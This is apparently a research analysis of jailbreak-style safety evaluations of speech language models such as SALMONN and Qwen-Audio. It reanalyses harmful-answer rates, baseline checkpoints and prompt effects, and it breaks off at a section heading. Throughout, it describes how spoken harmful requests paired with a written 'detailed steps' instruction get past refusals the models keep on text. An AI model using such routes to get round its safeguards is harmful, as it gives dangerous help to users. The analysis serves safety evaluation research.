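SALMONN 13B is the best documented of the models that don't use a base checkpoint. Tang and colleagues trained about 33 million parameters, roughly 0.24% of the whole model, and left Vicuna's weights unchanged. They call Vicuna a LLaMA model "fine-tuned to follow instructions", which sounds like an early version but could also describe version 1.5, which LMSYS built on Llama 2. Anyone comparing SALMONN with Vicuna has to find out which version it uses. Their paper specifies the 13B model, so it doesn't show which checkpoint the 7B release started from. It also doesn't show which one the successor described in *SALMONN-2* (2026) started from, because developers can change the backbone while keeping the name.

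SALMONN's training data probably included few safety examples, if any. The first stage used transcribed speech and captioned sounds. The second used about 2.3 million samples from twelve tasks, including translation, emotion recognition, and answering questions that ChatGPT had written about speech and music from text labels. The last stage used only twelve stories, which SALMONN itself had written about audio clips with its LoRA adapter scaled down.

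Alibaba's 2026 model family had much more training. The developers trained the language backbone and the adapter on about 20 million hours of data, mostly recordings with transcripts, and then on another million hours that also included spoken questions and dialogue. They switched to LoRA for the language backbone during instruction tuning, and finished with reinforcement learning and distillation from several teacher models. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* lists no safety examples in the data for the two large early stages.

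DeSTA2.5 probably uses an Instruct checkpoint, but the evidence is weak. Foo and Lee identify its backbone only as Llama 3.1, which the developers kept frozen. An account with the project's name uploaded a copy of the Instruct model, according to a page from the hosting company Featherless (*DeSTA-ntu/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, 2025). The team may have used that copy as the backbone or for something else, such as generating training data.

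### Mistakes about origins in other papers

Papers that evaluate many speech models often list the models' origins in a table, and these tables contain mistakes. Peng and colleagues say in their text that SpeechGPT's backbone is Vicuna-7B, but their table lists it as LLaMA-13B. The table also contradicts itself, because it gives the whole speech model 7 billion parameters, too few to contain a 13-billion-parameter backbone. SpeechGPT's classification depends on which backbone is correct, because Vicuna had learned refusals from ChatGPT, while LLaMA was a base checkpoint.

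The same paper has other errors. It describes SALMONN as reasoning over images and code, but Tang and colleagues built it for speech, music and other sounds. It also lists VITA-1.0 at 87 billion parameters, which may be a misreading of "8x7B" in the name of its Mixtral backbone, since eight times seven is only 56. The paper's other entries may be correct, but they need checking against the developers' reports.

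DiVA is very unlikely to have started from a base checkpoint, although a table by Peng and colleagues makes it look as if it did. The table lists DiVA's backbone as LLaMA-3-8B but has "Instruct" after the names of other Llama and Qwen backbones. The DiVA paper also says only "Llama 3" where it describes the model. To build DiVA, Held and colleagues kept Llama 3 frozen and trained the audio parts on about 3,500 hours of people reading English text aloud, so that the model would respond to a recording as it would to the transcript. This training could not have taught a base model to act as an assistant.

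DiVA behaves like a model built on an Instruct checkpoint. Paid raters preferred its answers to Qwen2-Audio's in 374 of 522 comparisons. When the researchers inspected 50 spoken questions, DiVA consistently followed the instruction to answer them, while Qwen-Audio-Chat transcribed the question instead 30% of the time. The researchers write that many open text models have already been refined to be helpful and harmless, and that their task is to transfer this behaviour to audio. Since the smaller DiVA started from an Instruct checkpoint, this is strong evidence that the 8-billion-parameter model did too.

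Held and colleagues compare DiVA with three earlier speech models, but the origin their table gives for each one conflicts with the developers' reports. The table lists SALMONN's language model as Alpaca instead of Vicuna. For Qwen-Audio-Chat it lists "Qwen Chat", but Alibaba describes pretrained Qwen-7B weights. For Qwen2-Audio it lists "Qwen2 Instruct", but Alibaba names Qwen-7B, a model from the previous generation. Qwen2-Audio's name may explain that last mistake, since the "2" refers to the generation of the speech model, not its backbone.

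The two Qwen mistakes are more serious for research on refusals. Both name a chat release where the starting checkpoint was probably a base model, which can make it look as if speech training removed refusals that the starting checkpoint never had. The possible mistake about DiVA would instead make a safety-trained starting checkpoint look like a base model.

Researchers sometimes assume that a backbone was safety-trained without naming the checkpoint. Foo and Lee describe speech models in general as built on text models that are "already safety-aligned". This may be true of all five models whose refusals they analyse, but they identify the backbones only by family. It isn't true of all speech models, because Qwen-Audio was built on a text model that wasn't safety-aligned.

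### Do developers still use base checkpoints?

Chat releases appear to have become a common starting point. Based on the entries from Peng and colleagues, VITA's developers moved from a base version of Mixtral in 2024 to Qwen2-7B-Instruct in 2025. Freeze-Omni and LLaMA-Omni also started from Instruct models. But GLM-4-Voice and Spirit LM started from base checkpoints, so a model's age doesn't fully explain the choice. The two 2026 models in the table don't show whether the practice continues. FireRedAudio's backbone is listed only by its family name, which could mean a base or a chat checkpoint because naming differs between families. Llama adds "Instruct" to the names of its chat releases, while the GLM-4-Voice entry marks the base checkpoint with "Base".

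How much developers train the language model afterward probably explains much of their choice of checkpoint. Developers who freeze the language model need one that can already hold a conversation, because their own training can't teach it to. DiVA and Freeze-Omni fit this pattern. Held and colleagues also show that the method copies the language model's faults. When asked whether plainly serious text is funny or sarcastic, Llama 3 nearly always argues that it is humorous, and DiVA answered "yes" more than 90% of the time.

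A base checkpoint makes more sense when developers plan to retrain the language model extensively. GLM-4-Voice and Spirit LM both represent speech as discrete tokens, which their backbones had to learn. Long training on speech could weaken the behavior a chat checkpoint had already learned, and the developers would then have to teach it to converse again. SALMONN's training suggests that this risk is real. After the first two stages, the model sometimes ignored an instruction and transcribed the recording instead, even though Vicuna's original weights were frozen. Tang and colleagues blamed the short, repetitive answers in the audio data.

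Developers rarely explain their choice of checkpoint. Chu and colleagues give no reason for using the pretrained Qwen-7B, although it suited a first stage in which the model completed tagged audio tasks and didn't yet hold conversations. For the 2026 family, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* cites Qwen's command of many languages, low computation per token, and ability to follow instructions. The last reason suggests that the developers used a chat release but doesn't prove it, because the pretraining data of recent Qwen base models can include instruction examples.

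## Qwen-Audio and the choice of a chat model as baseline

Yang and colleagues reported that Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio had an average "safety drop of 45.15%" compared with their language backbone, which they took to be Qwen-7B-Chat. But Alibaba built Qwen-Audio on the pretrained Qwen-7B, and probably built Qwen2-Audio on it too. The figure therefore compares the speech models with a separate chat model derived from Qwen-7B, and can't show by itself how much safety the speech training removed.

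Some of the 45.15 points may still be damage from speech training. The published rates are detailed enough to show how many of those points depend on the choice of backbone.

### The experiment

Yang and colleagues posted their study in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested the chat versions of Alibaba's two speech models (Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct), two SALMONN models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For every model except Gemini, they also tested a text model as a baseline.

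The questions came from FigStep, a test set designed for models that take images. Yang and colleagues dropped three of its ten categories (legal, financial and medical advice) and kept 350 questions on topics such as fraud, malware and hate speech. Google's text-to-speech system converted them to audio, so the recordings had none of the background noise or hesitation of ordinary speech.

Each model faced the questions in up to three forms:

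- **Plain text:** the written question and nothing else.
- **Prompted audio:** a recording of the question, with the written instruction "Please generate detailed steps for the question in the audio."
- **Prompted text:** the same instruction, with a written version of the question in place of the recording.

The researchers asked each question five times at a temperature of 1.0, at which replies vary between attempts. They ran the whole experiment three times, producing 5,250 replies for each model and form, and averaged the results. Llama Guard 3 judged which replies were harmful. In earlier work by the same group, its agreement with human judges was 0.747, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

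According to the paper, false alarms from the judge, Llama Guard, may make the rates slightly too high. They affect the per-question rate more, because it counts a question if any of its five replies is judged harmful. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, nearly 5% of questions with five safe replies would count as answered harmfully.

Each table cell gives the per-attempt rate followed by the per-question rate, both in percent. The audio-only row comes from an extra test of Qwen2-Audio, which can answer a recording without a written instruction.

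| Form of the question | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 7.47 / 19.71 | 6.59 / 20.95 | 2.17 / 8.10 |
| Prompted text | 19.49 / 44.00 | 10.93 / 28.48 | 7.09 / 21.81 |
| Audio alone | – | 10.06 / 25.43 | – |
| Prompted audio | 56.65 / 77.24 | 28.11 / 56.67 | – |

The rates vary a lot by topic. On prompted audio, Qwen-Audio's per-question rate ranged from 34.67% for adult content to 98.00% for malware. Qwen2-Audio's lowest and highest rates were in the same two categories, at 33.33% and 80.67%.

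The two models also differ in their safe replies, meaning any that don't give a harmful answer. Qwen2-Audio's safe replies to prompted audio were mostly explicit refusals beginning with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Qwen-Audio's safe replies looked much like its harmful ones. About three quarters of each kind began with "The", and only 3% of the safe ones began with "I'm". Many of its safe replies were probably irrelevant rather than refusals, so its harmful-answer rate understates how often it fails to refuse.

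### Where the 45.15 points come from

Yang and colleagues don't show how they calculated the drop, but their per-question rates reproduce it exactly. The two speech models average 66.96% on prompted audio, and Qwen-7B-Chat's rate on prompted text is 21.81%, a difference of 45.15 percentage points. With per-attempt rates, the difference is 35.29 points.

The paper attributes this gap to a conflict between the training needed to add audio and "the established safeguards of their backbone LLMs", and says that multimodal training "diluted" the backbone's safety. Both explanations depend on the speech models having started with Qwen-7B-Chat's safeguards.

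Qwen-7B-Chat acquired those safeguards through additional training that the pretrained model didn't receive. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alibaba tuned its chat models on curated data for conversation, tool use and safety, among other things. Alibaba also trained reward models to imitate human preferences and used them in reinforcement learning.

Test results also suggest that Qwen-7B-Chat had effective safety training. In a baseline test in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), it refused 99.4% of direct requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat refused the same share, the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 96.5%, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model refused 57.3%. Qwen-7B-Chat is therefore a strict standard for any model of its size, at least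 on requests like these.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

Four harmful-answer rates are relevant to the comparison:

- A: the speech model, on audio
- T: the speech model, on text
- B: the ancestor, on text
- C: the sibling, on text

Yang and colleagues calculated A − C. Adding and subtracting T and B leaves that difference unchanged and splits it into three:

A − C = (A − T) + (T − B) + (B − C)

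A − T is the effect of speech input. T − B is the net effect of speech adaptation on harmful answers to text, measured from the ancestor to the finished speech model. B − C is the difference between two text models, so speech adaptation does not affect it.

The equation holds for any value of B, but all four rates must be the same kind of rate and come from the same questions, wording and judge. The prompted conditions fit here because prompted text and prompted audio include the same request for detailed steps. Yang and colleagues did not publish the following split, which is calculated here from their per-question rates. They did not test the pretrained Qwen-7B, so B is unknown and the last two terms can only be calculated together, as T − C.

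| Difference, in percentage points | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model on audio − sibling on text (A − C) | 55.43 | 34.86 | 45.15 |
| Speech model on audio − speech model on text (A − T) | 33.24 | 28.19 | 30.72 |
| Speech model on text − sibling on text (T − C) | 22.19 | 6.67 | 14.43 |

About two thirds of the gap, 30.72 points, comes from comparing each speech model with itself. This comparison uses no text baseline, so the result holds whichever checkpoint Alibaba started from. Yang and colleagues are right that these models are much less safe when the question is given as speech under this prompt.

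But the finished speech models still gave far fewer harmful answers when the same questions were written, so whatever holds them back on text survived speech training and failed to work on audio. Those 30.72 points therefore don't represent safeguards that speech training erased. Speech training is still partly responsible, because it taught the models to act on spoken requests without teaching them to treat harmful speech as they treat harmful text.

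Yang and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of harmful questions and harmless counterparts written by GPT-4 Turbo, projecting them into two dimensions. Qwen-Audio separated harmful from harmless questions fairly well in text, but mixed them together in audio. Qwen2-Audio kept some separation in audio, though with a narrower boundary than in text. Such projections can distort distances, so they are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that the text safeguards remain and audio doesn't reliably trigger them.

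Part of the speech-input effect may come from the presence of audio rather than from speech. Yang and colleagues found that attaching meaningless audio, such as silence, to a written question changed Qwen-Audio's per-question rate by up to 32.58 points.

The baseline matters only for the other 14.43 points, most of which come from Qwen-Audio. Qwen2-Audio was not far behind Qwen-7B-Chat on prompted text, with a per-question rate only 6.67 points higher. With 350 questions, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two such rates is about 6.4 points if the samples are independent, and probably smaller here because the models answered the same questions.

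### The break-even point

The speech models' mean rate on prompted text is 36.24%. The 14.43 points therefore divide as follows:

14.43 = (36.24 − B) + (B − 21.81)

The first bracket is the average effect of speech adaptation on text, and the second is the difference between the ancestor and the chat release. The next table shows results for several values of B, on the assumption that Qwen-7B is the ancestor of both speech models. In the last three columns, a positive number means adaptation added harmful answers, and a negative number means it removed them.

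| Assumed per-question rate of Qwen-7B | Ancestor − sibling | Adaptation, Qwen-Audio | Adaptation, Qwen2-Audio | Adaptation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00% | −11.81 | +34.00 | +18.48 | +26.24 |
| 21.81% (same as the chat release) | 0 | +22.19 | +6.67 | +14.43 |
| 36.24% (break-even) | +14.43 | +7.76 | −7.76 | 0 |
| 50.00% | +28.19 | −6.00 | −21.52 | −13.76 |
| 70.00% | +48.19 | −26.00 | −41.52 | −33.76 |

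If Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to more than 36.24% of the questions, speech adaptation on average made the models safer on text. If its rate was between 28.48% and 44.00%, adaptation made Qwen-Audio less safe and Qwen2-Audio safer. The chat baseline understates the damage from adaptation only if Qwen-7B's rate was below 21.81%, because Qwen-7B would then have been safer than the chat model.

Speech adaptation could plausibly have made the models safer. Chu and colleagues kept Qwen-Audio's language model frozen at first, so any change in its behavior on text came from the later instruction tuning. That stage turned a base model into an assistant, which is much of what Alibaba's chat training did for Qwen-7B-Chat.

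Instruction tuning of this kind may bring out refusals even without safety examples. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues found that the small Qwen 1.5 base model refused through the same internal direction as its chat version. When they removed this direction, the base model almost stopped refusing, and when they strengthened it, the base models in the study refused more than 88% of harmful requests. They concluded that chat tuning mostly reinforced a mechanism that was already there. Training a model to answer as an assistant might also reinforce it, though nobody has tested this on Qwen-7B.

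The direction of the change is also hard to predict from the kind of training data. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned the speech model Audio Flamingo 3 on a quarter of a set of harmless questions selected for their similarity to harmful ones. Fine-tuning on the questions as text lowered its harmful-answer rate on AdvBench from 7.69% to 2.12%, while fine-tuning on the same questions as audio raised it to 20.19%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, text was usually more damaging than audio. These experiments started from finished speech models, so they don't give a value for Qwen-Audio, but they show that further training can move the rate either way.

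### What Qwen-7B's rate might have been

No published study seems to have tested the pretrained Qwen-7B on plainly worded harmful requests, so any estimate has to come from other base models. Most studies of those models take one reply to each direct request, so their results are comparable with the per-attempt rates for plain text rather than with the 36.24%. The two speech models average 7.03% per attempt on plain text. If Qwen-7B gave harmful answers in more than about 7% of attempts, adaptation made the models safer on average.

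Most base models tested so far would be above that threshold. In the test by Qi and colleagues, for example, the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma gave harmful replies to well over half of the requests, though that test used different questions and a different judge.

A Qwen base model is the main counterexample. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three modern base checkpoints on 200 direct harmful requests. Llama refused 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%, but Qwen refused 97.5%, so it gave harmful answers to at most 2.5%, which is below the threshold. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also notes that pretrained Qwen models refuse. If the 2023 Qwen-7B behaved the same way, Yang and colleagues were right that speech adaptation reduced safety on text, even though they tested the wrong checkpoint.

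Alibaba's description of Qwen-7B's pretraining gives some reason to expect refusals from the base model. Bai and colleagues mixed "high-quality instruction data" into the corpus and filtered web text partly with a model that detects offensive or inappropriate content. The base model had therefore seen examples of requests and answers before any chat training. Bai and colleagues don't say whether any of those answers were refusals, and they don't describe choosing any pretraining data to teach refusal.

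Qwen-7B probably gave harmful answers in more than 7% of attempts. It had no known safety training, and Qwen-7B-Chat got down to 7% only after Alibaba had trained it for safety. But this is a weak guess, because a later Qwen had a 97.5% refusal rate. Changes in Alibaba's pretraining data since 2023 could account for the difference between that model and Qwen-7B.

A low rate for Qwen-7B could also come from irrelevant replies rather than refusals. In that case, training the model to follow instructions would raise the rate without making it refuse less often.

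Testing Qwen-7B directly would take little compute, because the model has only 7 billion parameters and Yang and colleagues' design needs 5,250 replies for plain text and another 5,250 for prompted text.

### How much the wording changes the result

All the figures in the split depend on the written instruction that asks for detailed steps. Qwen2-Audio is the only model that Yang and colleagues tested with and without this instruction in both text and audio.

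| Qwen2-Audio, per-question rate | No instruction | Request for detailed steps | Increase from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20.95% | 28.48% | 7.53 |
| Audio | 25.43% | 56.67% | 31.24 |
| Increase from audio | 4.48 | 28.19 | |

Switching Qwen2-Audio's input from text to audio added 28.19 points when the question came with a written request for steps, and 4.48 points without that request. Most of the large effect of speech input therefore appears only with the written request. A person who simply talks to the model is closer to the audio-alone condition.

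The wording also changes which part of the gap between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen-7B-Chat is larger. With the instruction, the speech-input effect was about four fifths of the gap. With audio alone and plain text, the gap is 25.43 − 8.10 = 17.33 points. The speech-input effect accounts for 4.48 of these, or about a quarter, and the difference between the two models on text accounts for the other 12.85. The identity of the ancestor affects only the comparison between models on text, so it matters most under the simpler wording.

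One possible explanation is how Alibaba trained the model. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio for voice chat, in which the user only speaks, and for audio analysis, in which the user can supply a recording with a written instruction about it. A recorded question with a written request for steps looks like audio analysis. If the training data contained refusals mainly in voice chat, the model might treat the recording as material to process and not as a request it could decline. Chu and colleagues don't describe the data in enough detail to check this.

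The written instruction is also harmless by itself, so a model that relies mainly on the text of a prompt to detect danger would not detect any. Reliance on text can't fully explain Qwen2-Audio's results, though, because the model gave harmful answers to spoken questions in only 10.06% of attempts when there was no text.

In *SEA* (2025), a paper on a method for safety-training multimodal models, speech input had the opposite effect. The unmodified Qwen2-Audio had a harmful-answer rate of 14.66% on text and 7.70% on audio. These rates aren't comparable with Yang and colleagues' because the test conditions differ. But speech made the same model about 7 points safer in *SEA* and 28 points less safe in one of Yang and colleagues' conditions, so a single figure for the effect of speech input on Qwen2-Audio would mean little unless the prompt were also reported.

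### What the chat baseline can support

Qwen-7B-Chat is still a sensible baseline for judging how safe Alibaba's speech models could have been. It has the same architecture, size and pretraining as Qwen-7B, so its low rates show that safety training could make Qwen-7B refuse most of these questions in text. The speech models Alibaba released were less safe than the chat model it already had.

The comparison also helps a developer choosing between systems. Someone who wanted a voice assistant in 2023 could have connected a speech recogniser to Qwen-7B-Chat instead of using Qwen-Audio. With accurate transcripts, that cascade would have behaved much like the chat model on text. The gap between the two options doesn't depend on where Qwen-Audio came from, and for this purpose 45.15 points is a fair average for the two speech models under the prompted wording.

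The baseline supports the claim that these speech models gave harmful answers more often than a text model of the same family. To show that speech training removed safeguards the models once had, we would also need the rate of harmful answers from the language model they were built on. The baseline also does not show that a speech model built from Qwen-7B-Chat would have closed the whole gap. Such a model might have matched Qwen-7B-Chat on text and still given many more harmful answers to speech.

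Qwen2-Audio could be an exception, because Alibaba's report doesn't completely rule out that it started from the chat release. In that case Qwen-7B-Chat would be its ancestor, and the comparison on text would measure the effect of speech adaptation, as Yang and colleagues intended. Harmful answers would have increased by 6.67 points on prompted text and 12.85 on plain text, well short of the 34.86 that Qwen2-Audio contributed to the published average.

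## SALMONN and Vicuna: weak refusals before any speech training

Yang and colleagues chose the right baselines for SALMONN, comparing SALMONN-7B with Vicuna-7B v1.5 and SALMONN-13B with Vicuna-13B v1.1. The SALMONN paper doesn't give the Vicuna versions, but Tang and colleagues list v1.5 on the model card for SALMONN-7B and v1.1 on the card for SALMONN-13B. The training instructions from SALMONN's developers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance also name v1.1 for the 13B model. A difference between SALMONN and Vicuna on text therefore measures the effect of speech adaptation, because each baseline is the same Vicuna model that SALMONN was built on.

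The two SALMONN models differ in both size and underlying LLaMA version, since Vicuna v1.1 is built on the original LLaMA and v1.5 on Llama 2. Their results are also weak evidence about the successor, SALMONN-2 8B, which uses Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

Each cell below gives the per-attempt rate of harmful answers and then the per-question rate, in percent.

| Model and form of the question | 7B | 13B |
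|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, plain text | 39.96 / 68.19 | 21.26 / 48.76 |
| SALMONN, plain text | 24.00 / 32.76 | 38.86 / 45.43 |
| Vicuna, prompted text | 61.68 / 80.86 | 61.77 / 76.38 |
| SALMONN, prompted text | 50.46 / 63.90 | 62.57 / 70.29 |
| SALMONN, prompted audio | 52.06 / 67.33 | 68.76 / 75.33 |

On the prompted questions, both Vicuna models were already very unsafe in text. Counted per question, SALMONN did better on audio than Vicuna did on text, by 13.53 points for the 7B model and 1.05 for the 13B. SALMONN therefore had almost no safety to lose with this wording, but that doesn't mean it lost none, and some of the other numbers in the table show that it did lose some.

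### What the 69.14% average contains

Yang and colleagues' best-known figure is that open speech models gave harmful answers to 69.14% of spoken questions. This is the unweighted average of four per-question rates, two of which are for SALMONN.

| Speech model | Speech model, prompted audio | Text baseline, prompted text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 77.24 | 21.81 | +55.43 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 56.67 | 21.81 | +34.86 |
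| SALMONN-7B | 67.33 | 80.86 | −13.53 |
| SALMONN-13B | 75.33 | 76.38 | −1.05 |
| Mean | 69.1 | 50.2 | +18.9 |

The SALMONN pair contributes 35.67 of the average's 69.14 points, or 52%. With per-attempt rates, the average falls to 51.40% and the pair's share rises to 59%. On either measure, more than half of the average comes from speech models whose backbones had a higher per-question rate in text than the speech models had in audio.

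The average gap between the speech models and their baselines is about 19 points, far below the 45.15 points for the Qwen models alone. The 19-point average is hard to interpret because it combines a large rise measured from the wrong checkpoint with a small fall measured from the right one.

Yang and colleagues write that the Vicuna models "are not safety-aligned", and they don't claim that SALMONN lost safeguards. But the abstract gives the 69.14% figure without a baseline, so a reader could easily attribute all of it to damage from speech training.

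### Irrelevant replies can hide harm

Yang and colleagues attribute SALMONN's lower harmful-answer rates to "numerous irrelevant responses", which aren't refusals. They also don't think SALMONN became safer than Vicuna.

The opening words of the replies support this explanation for audio. More than half of SALMONN-7B's harmful replies to spoken questions began with "To", as did more than half of its safe ones. The next most common opening was "Sure", which does not begin a refusal. SALMONN-13B showed the same pattern, but Yang and colleagues say it gave fewer irrelevant replies because it is more capable, which would explain its higher rates.

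A likely cause is SALMONN's habit of transcribing a recording when asked to do something else, which Tang and colleagues call task over-fitting. Given a recording X and an instruction I, SALMONN looks for the reply Y with the highest probability P(Y|X, I). By Bayes' rule,

P(Y|X, I) = P(Y|X) · P(I|Y, X) / P(I|X)

The first factor is how probable the reply is given the recording but no instruction. It strongly favours transcripts and short captions because they made up much of SALMONN's audio training. It can outweigh the second factor, which is how well the instruction fits the reply.

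A brief final training stage on stories reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On ordinary factual questions read aloud, SALMONN-13B followed the instruction 29% of the time before that stage and 98% after it. Even then, it answered only 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 77% when Whisper transcribed them and Vicuna answered the transcripts. Mishearing can't be the main reason for this gap, because SALMONN got only 2.1% of words wrong when transcribing clean recordings, about the same as Whisper.

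Irrelevant replies could make SALMONN-7B look less willing to help with harmful requests than it is. Let r be the share of replies that address the request and h the share of those that are harmful. If the judge counts every irrelevant reply as safe, the rate of harmful replies per attempt is r × h. That rate was 52.06% for SALMONN-7B on audio and 61.68% for Vicuna-7B on text. If nearly all of Vicuna's replies were relevant, the two models were equally willing to help when 84% of SALMONN's were relevant (52.06/61.68). If only 70% of SALMONN's replies were relevant, 74% of those were harmful, and SALMONN was more willing than Vicuna. Yang and colleagues don't report r.

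For SALMONN-13B, the direction of the difference is clear without knowing r. Its per-attempt rate on audio was 6.99 points above Vicuna's on text, and adjusting for irrelevant replies would only widen the gap.

Text models show the same effect when they work in a language they handle badly. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested models that could open a web page before answering a harmful request. When the researchers translated the requests from English into lower-resource languages such as Igbo and Lao, four small open models opened the page more often (92.1% of the time, up from 61.7%) but gave harmful answers less often after opening it (52.7%, down from 64.3%). In a related test that required answers in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the replies judged harmless were genuine refusals, while 51.5% blamed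 language difficulties or were unusable as answers.

### A backbone near 80% has little left to lose

Vicuna-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 80.86% of the prompted questions, so SALMONN-7B's rate could have been at most 19.14 points higher. For the 13B model, the limit was 23.62 points. Neither SALMONN model could therefore have shown a 45-point rise, however badly speech training had damaged it. Qwen-7B-Chat started at 21.81%, which left room for a rise of up to 78.19 points.

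One way around this is to compare each pair's rise with the largest rise possible. The Qwen pair rose 45.15 of a possible 78.19 points, or 58%. The same proportional rise would have taken SALMONN-7B to about 92% and SALMONN-13B to about 90%, only 11 and 14 points above Vicuna. Irrelevant replies could cancel rises of that size. There is no direct evidence that SALMONN lost this much safety, but comparing it with Vicuna couldn't have ruled that out.

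Counting per question makes the ceiling effect worse. If the five attempts are independent, raising the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt from 10% to 30% raises the per-question rate from 41% to 83%. The same 20-point increase from 60% to 80% raises the per-question rate only from 99.0% to 99.97%, which is barely visible.

The per-attempt rates leave more room for refusals to weaken. Vicuna-13B gave harmful answers in only 21.26% of its attempts at the plain questions, and that rate nearly tripled when the prompt asked for detailed steps. So whether this Vicuna was "already unsafe" depends a lot on the prompt's wording, and a loss of refusals should be easiest to see on plain text.

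### SALMONN-13B answered harmfully more often, on fewer questions

On plain text, SALMONN-13B had a higher per-attempt rate than Vicuna (38.86% against 21.26%) but a lower per-question rate (45.43% against 48.76%). Converting the percentages to counts shows how both can be true, here for one run of 350 questions with five attempts each.

| Plain text | Questions with at least one harmful answer | Harmful answers in 1,750 attempts | Harmful answers per such question |
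|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 171 | 372 | 2.2 of 5 |
| SALMONN-13B | 159 | 680 | 4.3 of 5 |

Vicuna was inconsistent: even on questions where it gave at least one harmful answer, more than half of its replies were safe. For SALMONN-13B, only about one in seven replies to such questions was safe. It gave harmful answers more consistently and had lost most of Vicuna's intermittent safe replies. A user who asked once was nearly twice as likely to get a harmful answer from SALMONN as from Vicuna, but the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in five attempts was almost the same for both models.

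Perhaps SALMONN's replies simply vary less. Transcription has one correct output, so training on it could make a model's word choices more uniform, and five attempts at a question would then tend to come out alike. But this probably can't account for the whole rise. Suppose SALMONN always gave the kind of reply that Vicuna gave in the majority of its five attempts. Let m be the number of questions on which Vicuna's majority was harmful. Each of these used up at least three of its 372 harmful answers, and each of the other 171 − m questions used up at least one:

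3m + (171 − m) ≤ 372, so m ≤ 100

A hundred questions out of 350 is about 29%, roughly ten points below SALMONN's 38.86%, so SALMONN-13B must also have given harmful answers to some questions that Vicuna usually answered safely.

This is the best evidence of adaptation loss in the SALMONN results, because both models received text and Vicuna was SALMONN's actual backbone. It isn't conclusive, because Vicuna's standard introduction can cause refusals by itself, so some of the difference could come from the prompt if the SALMONN test left the introduction out. And SALMONN-7B changed in the opposite direction, falling from 39.96% for its Vicuna to 24.00%. Yang and colleagues also attribute that fall to irrelevant replies, but they analyzed opening words only for spoken questions.

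### Refusals that SALMONN gave in text and not in speech

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted refusals and harmful answers separately, which helps with this problem. The team synthesised each of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities each, making 8,320 recordings. At least three annotators had to agree on the emotion and intensity of each recording, or the team synthesised it again. The models always chose the most probable next token, so there was no random variation between attempts.

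The study's non-refusal rate is the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". Its unsafe rate is the share of replies that GPT-4o judged to follow the request and supply harmful information. The speech figures below are averages over the six voices, including the neutral one.

| Model | Non-refusal rate, text | Non-refusal rate, speech | Unsafe rate, text | Unsafe rate, speech |
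|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | 19.81% | 86.95% | 23.65% | 28.12% |
| SALMONN-13B | 30.38% | 75.19% | 48.46% | 73.55% |

From text to speech, SALMONN-7B's non-refusal rate rose by 67.14 points, but its unsafe rate rose by only 4.47 points. At least 58.83% of its replies to speech (86.95 − 28.12) contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. Some of these may have been sensible, harmless answers, but given SALMONN's record with spoken questions, many were probably irrelevant. SALMONN-13B's unsafe rate rose by 25.09 points, and nearly all of its non-refusals in speech could have been harmful. This fits the view that the larger model interprets more of its spoken input correctly.

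In the text columns, the unsafe rates are higher than the non-refusal rates. At least 3.84% of SALMONN-7B's replies and 18.08% of SALMONN-13B's must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still counted as unsafe, perhaps because the model apologised and then helped. So the phrase search overstates how often SALMONN refused in text.

The 7B model lost too many refusals for this to explain. Refusal phrases appeared in 80.19% of its text replies. Even if every unsafe text reply had contained one, 56.54% of the replies would still have been safe refusals. In speech, only 13.05% of replies had a refusal phrase, so real refusals fell by at least 43 percentage points.

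Vicuna can't explain those missing refusals, because SALMONN-7B, which contains Vicuna's weights, declined the same requests when they were written. The ability to refuse had therefore survived speech training but failed on spoken requests. These results also cast some doubt on the idea that irrelevant replies explain SALMONN-7B's low unsafe rate on plain text. Its unsafe rate here, 23.65%, is almost the same as the 24.00% that Yang and colleagues found, and most of its safe replies were refusals. The requests and judges differed, however, so the match may be a coincidence.

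Emotion seems to matter less than the switch to speech. In the neutral voice, SALMONN-7B's non-refusal rate was already 82.69%, and its unsafe rate was 34.23%, the highest of the six voices. In the angry voice, the non-refusal rate rose to 91.28% but the unsafe rate fell to 22.31%. Perhaps the model interpreted angry speech less accurately.

How much of the change comes from sound is still unclear. Feng and colleagues paired the recordings with a written prompt telling the model to respond to the speech, but gave the text requests on their own. In results from Yang and colleagues, going from plain text to prompted audio raised SALMONN-13B's per-attempt rate by 29.90 points, and changing the prompt while keeping the question in text accounted for 23.71 of those points. For SALMONN-7B, it accounted for 26.46 of 28.06 points. The prompt Yang and colleagues used asked for detailed steps, which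 is a stronger instruction than asking for a response. Still, the emotion study can't separate the effect of the speech from that of the added prompt.

### Telling a refusal from a failure to understand

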